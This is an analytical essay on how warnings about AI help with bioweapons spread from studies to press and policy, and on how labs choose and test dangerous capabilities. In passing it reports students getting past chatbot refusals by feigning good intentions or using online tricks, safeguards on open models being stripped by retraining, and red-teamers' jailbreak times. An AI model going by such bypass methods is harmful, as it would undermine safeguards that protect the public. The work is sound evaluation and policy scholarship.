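The framework also explains outcomes more easily than it predicts them. An analyst can attribute public panic to amplification and public indifference to attenuation after the fact. The paper that introduced the framework left open whether it would ever predict which risks cause an uproar. Defenders answer that it connects findings from psychology, sociology and media research, and that researchers can test its separate parts, as Jagiello and Hills did. This is a fair defence of the framework as a guide to research, but it means that calling the process "amplification" is not enough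 to establish why engineered pathogens became a priority.

A narrower test, which avoids both problems, is to compare each station's claim with the one it received and check whether anyone produced new evidence in between. Suppose a company says its models might help an attacker in three years, and a newspaper reports that they already do. If nobody ran an experiment in between, the newspaper amplified the claim, whatever the true risk. If an experiment did find that the models help now, the stronger wording was justified. Another sign of amplification is that concern does not ease after a good study finds no such help.

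Repeating a warning with its original uncertainty does not amplify it, even if officials then take precautions. An amplified warning can still turn out to be right.

### Predicted molecules become "bioweapons"

The chain began with chemistry in 2020, when Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how AI drug-discovery software might be misused. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* recounts how Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina took their own software, which normally helped them avoid toxic compounds, and set it to look for them instead. In under six hours on a 2015 Mac, it generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic than a notorious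 nerve agent. Ekins and Urbina did not make or test any of the molecules.

They published the result with two co-authors in March 2022, in a commentary in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Ekins later showed its opening summary to the US National Academies in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The summary refers to "biochemical weapons" and to a thought experiment that became "a computational proof". Neither phrase makes clear that the proof concerned what the software could be made to search for, and "biochemical weapons" already blurs the line between a poison and a disease.

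Tech Brew (2022), a technology newsletter, told readers within days that drug-discovery algorithms could "easily be inverted to develop bioweapons". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a press release from a co-author's university, called the paper a "wake-up call". By August, Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, introduced the paper as proof that the model could design thousands of weapons at least as toxic as the nerve agent. Retellings had begun to present the molecules' predicted toxicity as fact, and some described chemical weapons as biological ones, although no one had done any further experiments. The original result also provides little evidence about pandemics, since a toxic molecule cannot spread from person to person.

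Other readers objected to the warning. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, mocked the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons when the world already had enough of them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley repeated her argument about past weapons programmes to Scientific American and said that regulation might be premature. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a much later review, notes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect the software but did not establish that any new molecule was toxic. By the time of that review, the researchers who conducted the study had briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

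### The chatbot tests and a box of test tubes

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked outside specialists to red-team the model, or try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. In an informal comparison with search engines described in the system card, GPT-4 sometimes saved the testers several hours of research. It could rework some known compounds, including harmful ones, but the testers failed to get it to engineer new ones. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone make a weapon.

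That September, researchers at GovAI drew on the card in a paper on open-source AI, reporting that a tester had used GPT-4 to devise a new molecule and order it for delivery to the tester's house. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), checked the card and found that the tester had first connected GPT-4 to four specialised tools, and that the compounds resembled a cancer drug. Anyone able to build such a system probably needed little help from GPT-4.

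Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to test its models. In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's executive chair and a former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed officials at the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with him carrying a small black box of a dozen test tubes. According to the article, the tubes held ingredients that could cause the next pandemic "if assembled correctly", and "an AI chatbot had given him the deadly recipe".

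The box of test tubes is an excellent example of a symbol in Kasperson's sense because it makes an abstract danger visible. But it leaves out the step that sceptics consider hardest. The phrase "if assembled correctly" stands in for all the tacit knowledge that Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote about. The article appeared more than a year after the briefing, so it is better evidence of how the story was told in 2024 than of what officials concluded in 2023.

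Casagrande was more careful in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), which he sent in December 2023 to a forum on AI risk convened by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. He explains that his team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of an attack and asked each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right at least some of the time. Older versions did significantly worse, so he expected the errors to fade within a year or so.

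He then wrote that the exercise could not establish whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. "No sufficiently large, empirical comparisons" yet existed, he wrote, and he called this a major shortcoming of the work. He was nevertheless "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could already do, and the scene with the black box conveys that alarm without his doubts.

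### One hour in a classroom

Esvelt's group ran the most widely cited experiment of 2023. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. After an hour they had the names of four viruses, links to published methods and suggestions for how someone without laboratory skills might get help. Some chatbots refused some requests, but the students usually got around the refusals by claiming good intentions or using tricks they found online.

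Soice and colleagues conclude in the abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". They are far more cautious later in the paper, where they say that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process" of reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to start one. The students had no time to work through a laboratory method with a chatbot, and earlier classes had already introduced them to biological risk. In the note on methods, Soice and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative classroom exercise and contrast it with rigorous experiments. No group worked without chatbots, and students could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise could not show whether chatbots provided any uplift.

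The amplification began in the paper's own abstract. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, then went further in an overview of catastrophic risks, which cited the exercise and stated that chatbots could provide "step-by-step instructions about how a person could create" the deadliest known pathogens. The actual result was weaker, because the students had received links to instructions that scientists had already published, and a search engine can provide links too.

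Esvelt and his co-authors had a reason to publish quickly. They thought the weakness was serious enough to justify a warning, and they wanted outside specialists to test new models and wanted DNA suppliers to check every order. Unlike these proposals, the abstract's forecast depends at least in part on proof that a chatbot gives more help than a search engine, because it treats chatbots as the source of access that the internet might already provide.

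### The Senate hears a forecast

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee. According to Fox News, he said that current models could fill in some of the harder steps in making a weapon, though only "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this trend, he saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years models would supply all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large attacks. He added that Anthropic had briefed government officials, all of whom found the results "disquieting".

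His evidence was private. In a post that month, Anthropic said that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and that the extra help to an attacker was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It did not publish scores, describe a comparison group or quantify "small". The senators had to trust the company, much as reporters in 1999 had to trust the intelligence available to Clinton.

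Amodei's hedges were clear, and press reports of the hearing kept most of them. Policy papers kept fewer. The same GovAI paper presented a forecast about models of 2025 or 2026 as a finding about a 2023 model. It said testing had found "significant potential for biosecurity risk" in Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, citing the company's post and, in support, a newspaper report of the testimony.

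The audience was also growing. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Anthropic had warned the UN Security Council of the same danger earlier in July, and that seven AI companies had made safety pledges at the White House four days before the hearing. Biden promised an executive order.

Amodei's forecast included a date, which makes it easier to check than many. Anthropic took its precautions with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, slightly ahead of his schedule. That September, Anthropic still wrote that its models could not do science autonomously at an expert level.

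### The order and the summit

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to give the government information, including safety test results, about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

A lower threshold for biological models made sense because they are much smaller than chatbots, and a single threshold would have missed nearly all of them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had also argued that these specialised design tools pose a different danger from chatbots, since they may help experts to create something worse than nature has produced. But the testing of GPT-4, Casagrande's questions, the classroom exercise and Amodei's testimony all concerned chatbots, which learn mostly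 from ordinary text, so the lower threshold did not apply to them. Concern about chatbots therefore helped lead to a rule about biological models, although the few biosecurity tests published by then had assessed only language models.

The order was still a fairly mild response. It asked companies for information and banned nothing. Like Soice and colleagues, it called for better screening of DNA orders, but specialists had wanted that since 2006, so the classroom exercise is unlikely to be the reason it was included.

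The British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation. The declaration cites no experiments and gives no probabilities, as diplomatic statements rarely do, but advocates could now quote 28 governments without mentioning how limited the published evidence was.

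The people who had raised the warning went on to discuss the rules. On 29 November the Center for Health Security (2023) at Johns Hopkins held a meeting with staff from Gryphon, MIT and RAND on what US law might require of AI developers. Governments need specialists for this work and had few to choose from, but this meant that the same small group interpreted the evidence and advised on the response.

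### Checking the footnotes

By autumn 2023 the argument had moved to open-source AI, where a developer publishes the model itself, so anyone can run it, change it and remove its safeguards. If chatbots gave real help with pathogens, publishing them would be hard to justify. 1a3orn tested that argument by following every citation about biological risk in the GovAI paper.

1a3orn's essay sets two conditions for taking the claim seriously. The model must provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle to making a weapon. The second condition matters because removing one obstacle achieves little if others account for nearly all of the difficulty. 1a3orn compares this to nuclear weapons, where governments control enriched uranium but not physics textbooks.

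None of the citations met both conditions. Some concerned chemistry or other kinds of AI. Anthropic's statements were relevant, but the data behind them were secret. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* offered reasoned speculation and acknowledged that nobody knew whether chatbots taught dangerous topics better than search engines did. Much of the rest led back to the classroom exercise, which had no comparison group. At least four documents cited that one-hour exercise, including some that GovAI cited separately. Kasperson and colleagues had observed that people believe a statement more readily when they hear it from several sources, and here the sources were repeating each other.

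The essay also covers a second paper from Esvelt's circle, which tested an open model from Meta with its safeguards removed. People with some training in biology used the model to find many, but not all, of the steps for obtaining a dangerous virus. The researchers had already found every step in published sources, and again they had no comparison group that used only the internet.

One of that paper's authors replied, accepting that a comparison group using search engines would have made the study much stronger and that it did not show any increase in risk from the open models of the day. But the author thought 1a3orn had missed that chatbots are useful as cheap tutors, which can explain a method, answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong, as a senior student does in a laboratory. The author also argued that anyone who expects AI to speed up medical research should expect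 it to speed up harmful research too. 1a3orn answered that a would-be attacker could get most of this tutoring from any chatbot by asking innocent questions, so restricting only open models would achieve little.

Other readers objected that GovAI had been writing about future models. A footnote in its paper says that the authors "do not claim that existing models are already too risky". 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to this, but pointed out that the paper also advises governments to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous. A co-author of the GovAI paper accepted the criticism of the paper's biological evidence and of how strongly it had put its case.

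The essay has mistakes of its own. Its evidence that experts admired the GovAI paper consists of posts by people who helped write the paper. It says GovAI exaggerated the GPT-4 system card by calling some compounds "harmful", although the card does say that some of them could hurt people. It also concludes that no useful experiment existed, but does not consider the card's informal comparison with search engines.

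1a3orn's most hostile suggestion was that Open Philanthropy, which had funded many of the organisations in the chain, might have been paying for evidence to support a ban it already wanted. Someone who worked at one of them replied that the funder had hardly ever asked for specific work. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written one of the more sceptical papers.

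The essay was right on its central point that, in 2023, the citations did not show that chatbots helped novices more than the internet did. The tutoring argument was a forecast, and later evidence gives it more support. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models often raised novices to expert level, though only on tasks done at a computer.

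### Results that travelled less far

The reassuring findings of the period were easy to miss. OpenAI reported in one sentence of a long system card that its testers had failed to get new compounds out of GPT-4. The sceptical paper from the Future of Humanity Institute argued that developing a working weapon is a far greater obstacle than learning the basic science. 1a3orn searched the institute's website and the two main online forums of the effective altruism and AI safety communities, and found no mention of the paper.

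Casagrande's statement included a mixed result from an early trial that RAND had run with Gryphon. Teams with a chatbot wrote better operational plans than teams with only the internet, but the scientific parts of their plans were not significantly better. RAND's full report, in January 2024, found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. People on the effective altruism forum soon discussed it, and some reasonably cautioned that the models still had their safeguards, so an open model without them might help more.

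Newspapers and magazines ran more dramatic stories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* collects some of the headlines, including Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy". Seven months after RAND's null result, Bloomberg introduced its readers to the subject through the story of Casagrande's black box. These are only examples, and a full count of the coverage might show a different pattern. But they fit what Slovic would predict, because a null result gives readers little to dread.

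Official attention then fell sharply, for reasons that had little to do with biology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. Donald Trump's administration cut the team in 2025, and The Jerusalem Post reports that at times nobody there worked only on biological security. Trump also revoked Biden's order, which ended its lower threshold for biological models. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes this as the latest turn in a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest that has lasted nearly 30 years.

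The US government responded strongly when the public evidence was weak, then pulled back in 2025 as that evidence grew stronger. Semafor reported that officials were rebuilding the team by August 2026, two months after the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly asked for laws against AI-made bioweapons.

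## Why the scenario is easy to test, and how testing narrows it

The warnings of 2023 made engineered pathogens prominent, but a developer that wants to act on a warning has to turn it into a test, and some dangers are much easier to test for than others. At least two companies openly consider ease of testing when they decide which dangers to track. The tests they can feasibly run then influence which attackers and weapons they study.

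### How a danger gets onto the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the closest attention for "tracked categories" of ability, which the company measures before each major release. A category has to meet five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
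- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, nobody could produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

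Dangers that don't meet the criteria for tracked categories but could still cause severe harm may become "research categories", for which OpenAI promises to develop better threat models and tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A danger therefore gets the closest attention partly because someone has already worked out how to test for it. These criteria may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is revising the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

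G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, also says it ranks abilities by their potential impact and by "how feasibly they can be measured and monitored" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It monitors biological threats and cyberattacks, and lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible later additions.

This preference makes sense because a company could promise to respect a threshold that nobody can measure and never have to act on it. For the same reason, policies set limits on what a model can do and seldom on the harm it is likely to cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as "easier to evaluate than its risk". METR notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now also requires companies to define levels of risk that "are measurable".

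The drawback is that a danger can be serious even if nobody can measure it. Companies can also rank only the dangers they have thought of. When Stelling and colleagues graded twelve policies, most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### Five threats against the five criteria

OpenAI's definitions, applied to five threats, give roughly the following results. Several of the entries are judgements that a reasonable person could dispute.

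| Threat | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, for a novice attacker | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the largest scale | Yes, in scale and cost | Yes |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Concentration of power | Yes | No | Not in deaths or dollars | Probably | Possibly irremediable |
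| Gradual loss of human influence | Disputed | No | Not in deaths or dollars | Probably | Possibly irremediable |

The pathogen scenario suits testing because it has an attacker, a series of steps and a clearly severe outcome. OpenAI thinks a new pathogen of the worst kind could kill millions, and that society has few safeguards to stop it. The scenario meets the "net new" criterion less easily. The Soviet Union had a vast biological weapons programme decades before chatbots existed, so a known weapon counts as "new" only when someone who could not have made it before now can. The criterion therefore focuses testing on novices, unless the threat model involves a pathogen worse than any that exists.

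Cyberattacks are easier to measure than pathogens. Testers can put real software in an isolated environment and see whether a model breaks into it, so the test closely resembles the attack, although the isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. Nobody can test a pathogen that way. OpenAI has tracked cyber abilities all along, and in August 2026 it used its existing threshold to decide that Astra needed tighter security. Ease of testing may therefore explain why pathogens and cyberattacks both receive more attention than the other three threats, but it can't explain why pathogens, rather than cyberattacks, became the central scenario.

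OpenAI's list once included mass manipulation, under the name "persuasion". The company removed it in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, citing the definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. Testers can measure whether a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's mind, but it is much harder to show that thousands of changed minds led to a riot or a lost election, because journalists, parties and other voters also influence the result. Propaganda was also already effective enough with the tools available in 2021.

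A company can still decide to test for harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk levels for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for manipulation. It prefers to watch for influence operations after a model's release. That is sensible for this danger, because a campaign is easier to recognise from the behaviour of many accounts than from a single test answer.

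A small group with enough capable AI could plausibly concentrate power, because it might no longer need the cooperation of officials, soldiers or employees, who can now refuse. But the abilities it would use, such as planning, programming and analysing data, are ones that any employer wants. The danger depends on who commands the models and whether anyone can stop them, which no test of a model can reveal. A takeover might also kill few people and leave the economy intact, and it would then not count as severe under OpenAI's definition, even if it were permanent.

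Gradual loss of human influence is even harder to test for. In this scenario, people and institutions hand decisions to AI one at a time because AI is cheaper or better, until human choices have little effect on what happens. Unlike loss of control, this does not require any AI system to disobey anyone. A threat model has to identify who causes the harm, and here almost everyone contributes to it, usually for good reasons. Any evidence would come from years of statistics about work and government, long after a developer had finished testing a particular model.

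The requirement to measure therefore excludes some dangers, but the definition of severity excludes mostly the same ones. OpenAI also applies its criteria somewhat flexibly. It tracks AI self-improvement, even though that would not hurt anyone directly, because faster progress could bring other dangers before people were ready. Its test is whether a model helps its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, which suggests that a developer can find an indirect measure if it is worried enough.

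By contrast, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories in 2025, despite their severity. The company cited the difficulty of obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment, and wrote that the subject "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". Biology has far more published research and many more specialists without security clearances, so a company can build a test without classified information.

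### What testers can do, and what it costs them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides biological tests into question sets, red-team exercises and controlled studies. It lists 18 papers, posts and system cards from 2023 and 2024 that describe or mention such tests. Twelve involved question sets, six a controlled study and six a red-team exercise, with some using more than one method. The list is incomplete, but one would expect question sets to be the most common because they cost the least to run.

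Question sets take a lot of work to write but little to reuse. Once specialists have agreed on the questions and answers, software can put them to every new model and compare the scores. OpenAI values this because it now releases models more often, and it runs a set of automated tests on each one its policy covers. The results can determine whether it also carries out what it calls "deep dives", which it keeps for cases where its internal safety group wants more evidence. These may include interviews with experts, tests by outsiders or laboratory studies.

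A correct answer shows that a model has some knowledge, but not whether a person could use that knowledge. Some question sets cover only general biology, which is as necessary for medical research as for anything dangerous.

Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring the skills that sceptics emphasise. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described it in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Each question presents an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and lists perhaps ten possible explanations. Several may be right, and the test-taker must find all of them to get any credit. Virologists wrote the questions and reviewed them over several rounds, which took a lot of scarce expert time.

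The designers then gave specialists only the questions in their own areas of expertise, and the best models of early 2025 still scored about twice as high as the specialists. Moulange thinks this refuted the idea that tacit knowledge would always protect the world from amateurs. Models did turn out to have access to much laboratory know-how, but a written test can include only what experts managed to put into words. Moulange concedes that it can't assess physical skills, such as how someone holds a pipette.

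Specialists in a red-team exercise can follow up on whatever looks promising, including dangers that nobody thought to put in a question set. They can also check whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. But their time is expensive, and another team might get different results from the same model.

In planning exercises, such as Anthropic's trials of written attack plans, people stand in for the attacker. The developer has to recruit enough people for a fair comparison and find specialists to grade the plans. The graders assess a document, and a persuasive plan may fail at the first practical step. A model that mainly improves someone's writing could also make a weak plan look better than it is.

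Laboratory trials are the most demanding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes an uplift trial in which novices simulate the central steps of an attack. This requires a laboratory, trained supervisors and much more of each participant's time. By the end of a long trial, the developer may have released a newer model. The participants also work openly, with legal supplies and someone to keep them safe. A real attacker would lack these advantages, though he might be more determined than a paid volunteer.

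### The distance between a score and a risk

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed this research in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026). The review focuses on what the tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

The expected deaths from attacks using engineered pathogens in a year are roughly the number of people who attempt one, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the average number of deaths when it does. Tests of AI models mainly address the chance of success, usually only part of it, and reveal almost nothing about how many people want to try.

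Success also depends on a chain of steps. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a would-be attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of four and a 1% chance of completing the fifth. The overall chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%. A model that made the four easier steps certain would raise this only to 1%, even though it might score very well on questions about them. A model that raised the chance of completing the hardest step from 1% to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten, even though its average score across all five steps might hardly change.

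People disagree about which steps are hardest. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, accepts that a model without safeguards could help with handling, growing and storing a pathogen. He thinks obtaining the right pathogen and spreading it effectively are bigger obstacles, and complains that warnings about AI always seem to leave these out. The complaint is too broad as a criticism of the tests, because OpenAI's questions cover every stage from the first idea to the release. But his objection does apply to what the scores can prove, because answering a question about how to obtain something is very different from obtaining it.

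Scores can also make a model look safer than it is. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are generally not good enough to rule out a given harmful ability. OpenAI treats each measurement as a minimum because users may later find better ways to get results from a model. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. OpenAI adds that some tests can help to rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that a model can score well on them without having reached that level. This makes a high score weak evidence of danger.

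Safeguards create a further gap, because testers usually want to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, while the public uses a version that may. When Turner asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he ended up checking the paper by hand. A determined attacker would try harder to get around a refusal. Moulange says this now takes the best testers at the UK AI Security Institute hours with leading closed models, up from minutes in the past. On models that anyone can download, a user can remove the refusals with a little extra training.

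### Why so many trials study novices

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that most published biological thresholds are slight variations on the idea that a model should not significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, make or use a biological threat. G42, for example, worries about an individual with "only introductory biology experience", according to the policy extracts in METR's survey.

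Moulange thinks this has distorted the field. He and his colleagues distinguished five kinds of attacker: novices, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of skill and resources. He argues that AI helps most in the middle of this range. According to the summary published with his interview, trials concentrated on novices instead because the Frontier Model Forum had built its thresholds around them and because undergraduates are "cheap and plentiful test subjects".

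The claim about cost is plausible, although Moulange gives no figures for it. A university has thousands of undergraduates who will give up an afternoon for a modest payment, but far fewer virologists, whose time costs more. Developers may also have started with the threat model of the lone amateur, inherited from the bioterrorism debate, and then found that suitable participants were cheap. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both would lead to the same trials.

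Wiblin used an S-shaped curve to explain why people with intermediate skill have the most to gain from advice. Someone with almost no skill will fail however much advice he gets, and a leading expert hardly needs any. For people between them, a little help can turn a likely failure into a likely success. Moulange compared this to AI coding tools, which help experienced programmers much more than beginners. Who gains the most also depends on the task. A very difficult project might be possible only for a state, even with AI, while novices might gain the most from help with a crude chemical attack.

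The best defence of starting with novices is that they are by far the largest group whose abilities AI could change. The number of extra successful attacks is

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *N* is the number of people who try, *p*₀ is their chance of success without AI and *p*₁ is their chance with it. Suppose that 1,000 novices try and that AI raises their chance from 1% to 2%. That adds ten successes. If 20 trained biologists try, and their chance rises from 40% to 60%, AI adds only four, although each biologist gained 20 times as much as each novice.

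The conclusion depends heavily on the novices' initial chance of success. If it rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%, it still doubles, but 1,000 novices add an average of 0.1 successful attacks, and the biologists matter much more. The formula also ignores the possibility that skilled attackers would make something deadlier. Nobody knows how many people in either group would try.

Trials are badly suited to settling this question. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% at the usual level of statistical significance. For a rise from 40% to 60%, they would need fewer than 100 per group. Novices are the cheapest people to recruit, but they would rarely complete the whole task, so a trial of it would need a large number of them. Researchers can instead test smaller steps at which novices sometimes succeed,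 but then they have to guess how the steps combine.

Moulange said in January 2026 that researchers had looked for evidence that AI gives novices real help and mostly not found it, whereas Anthropic's studies showed growing benefits for biologists with doctorates. However, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported large gains for novices on work done at a computer. Moulange objects to testing novices only when it displaces tests with experts.

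### Scientists and their specialised tools

History supports some of his concern. Moulange gives Bruce Ivins, the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, as an example of the highly capable individual. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five misuse cases involving scientists. Five cases can't show how common such misuse is, and a company learns only about the misuse it detects. But the cases are relevant to the design of trials, because a study of undergraduates leaves out scientists.

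Safety policies also cover experts. Anthropic and OpenAI set separate thresholds for them, Microsoft's policy refers to people with doctorates, and Meta's describes well-resourced groups of skilled people. Yet companies mainly test for only one of the kinds of attacker their policies describe. Anthropic's studies with trained biologists are an exception, and they suggest that the obstacle to such testing is mostly expense.

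Specialised biological models are harder to test in the usual way, because users need training to judge what the models produce. Comparing undergraduates with and without such a model would show little, because few of them could use it. Testers would need to work with trained scientists or check the model's designs in a laboratory. Moulange says that researchers used one such model to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that many of these worked in the laboratory and some outperformed natural ones.

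According to Moulange, most of these models are completely open, including their code and training data. A company that filters its chatbot's answers therefore can't control what someone does with a specialised model from elsewhere. Developers can test whether their chatbots make such models easier to use, and the Frontier Model Forum includes this in its list of abilities to examine. G42 acknowledges in its policy that less research has been done on evaluating specialised biological tools, but still considers it critical to develop measures for them. Its stated preference for abilities it can feasibly measure would be a reason to give these tools lower priority.

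### Chemical weapons, organised groups and states

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist at a British think tank, criticise a different narrowing in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026). They welcome the attention to pandemics but argue that AI companies and their advisers have fixed on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that don't spread between people get too little scrutiny as a result.

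They also object to using virus tests as a stand-in for everything else, because making a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps. OpenAI similarly prioritizes biological tests and treats the results as indicators for both biological and chemical threats, though it builds safeguards against both. OpenAI justifies this by the greater potential severity of biological threats.

That reasoning works if a model becomes dangerous in biology no later than it does in chemistry. Wiblin's remark about crude chemical attacks suggests that chemistry may come first. If a simple chemical weapon is easier to make than a pathogen, a model might give a novice useful help with chemistry before it reaches the biology threshold, and the warning would come too late. OpenAI could answer that the damage would be smaller. Even Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo fell far below the thousands of casualties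 that the *Preparedness Framework* requires.

This answer is weaker under the newer legal definition. In its document for European and Californian regulators, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident. Many more chemical attacks would meet that threshold, but the company still puts biological tests first.

Hersman and Nelson add that someone who asks about chemicals or explosives today may be preparing for a biological attack later, so a company that watches only for the worst case could miss early signs. They give no example of this. They also judge companies by what those companies publish, and a developer might run chemical tests without describing them.

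Mauroni doubts most of the argument. He asks which terrorist groups have such ambitions, and why a state with a working weapons programme would need a chatbot. He thinks having intelligence services watch potential attackers would work better than regulating AI. His question about states fairly challenges the idea that they are the neglected danger, although he overlooks weaker programmes that lack experts. His preference for intelligence work is less convincing as a reason not to test, because intelligence services can miss a person who has no known group and has told nobody.

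As a remedy, Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which cleared staff from governments and companies share what they know. Governments hold classified intelligence about states and terrorist groups, while companies can see how people use their models. Mauroni doesn't expect such partnerships to happen. Without some such arrangement, a company that wants to test whether its model would help a state programme would have to guess what the programme's staff already know, and it could not measure uplift without that baseline.

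## How companies and governments copied one another

Developers did not draw up their lists of dangers independently. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and anyone drafting a later policy or law could read all three. The agreement among these policies and laws may be strong or very weak evidence about the danger, depending on why each newcomer agreed. Economists and sociologists have described three processes that make people or organisations alike, which are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same result.

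### Three ways to end up agreeing

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they could not communicate with that person. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he reported that most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. They chose the station because they expected the other person to choose it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. It helps only people who gain by matching each other, and it need not be a good answer in any other way.

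In an information cascade, people want to be right and gain nothing from matching others' choices. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the standard model in 1992. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not why. After a few people have chosen, their choices together outweigh any one person's evidence, so a sensible newcomer follows them even when her own evidence points the other way. The next person then learns nothing new from her choice. This differs from Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, which works through repetition.

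In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that lead organisations in the same field to resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Imitative pressure arises when managers are unsure what to do and copy an organisation that seems successful. Professional pressure comes from people who trained together, move between employers and take the same idea of good practice with them. An organisation that gives in to these pressures looks more legitimate, whether or not it works any better.

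### A cascade in numbers

Suppose developers decide one at a time whether to rank engineered pathogens or some other danger first. One answer is right, both are equally likely at the start, and each developer's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. A developer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

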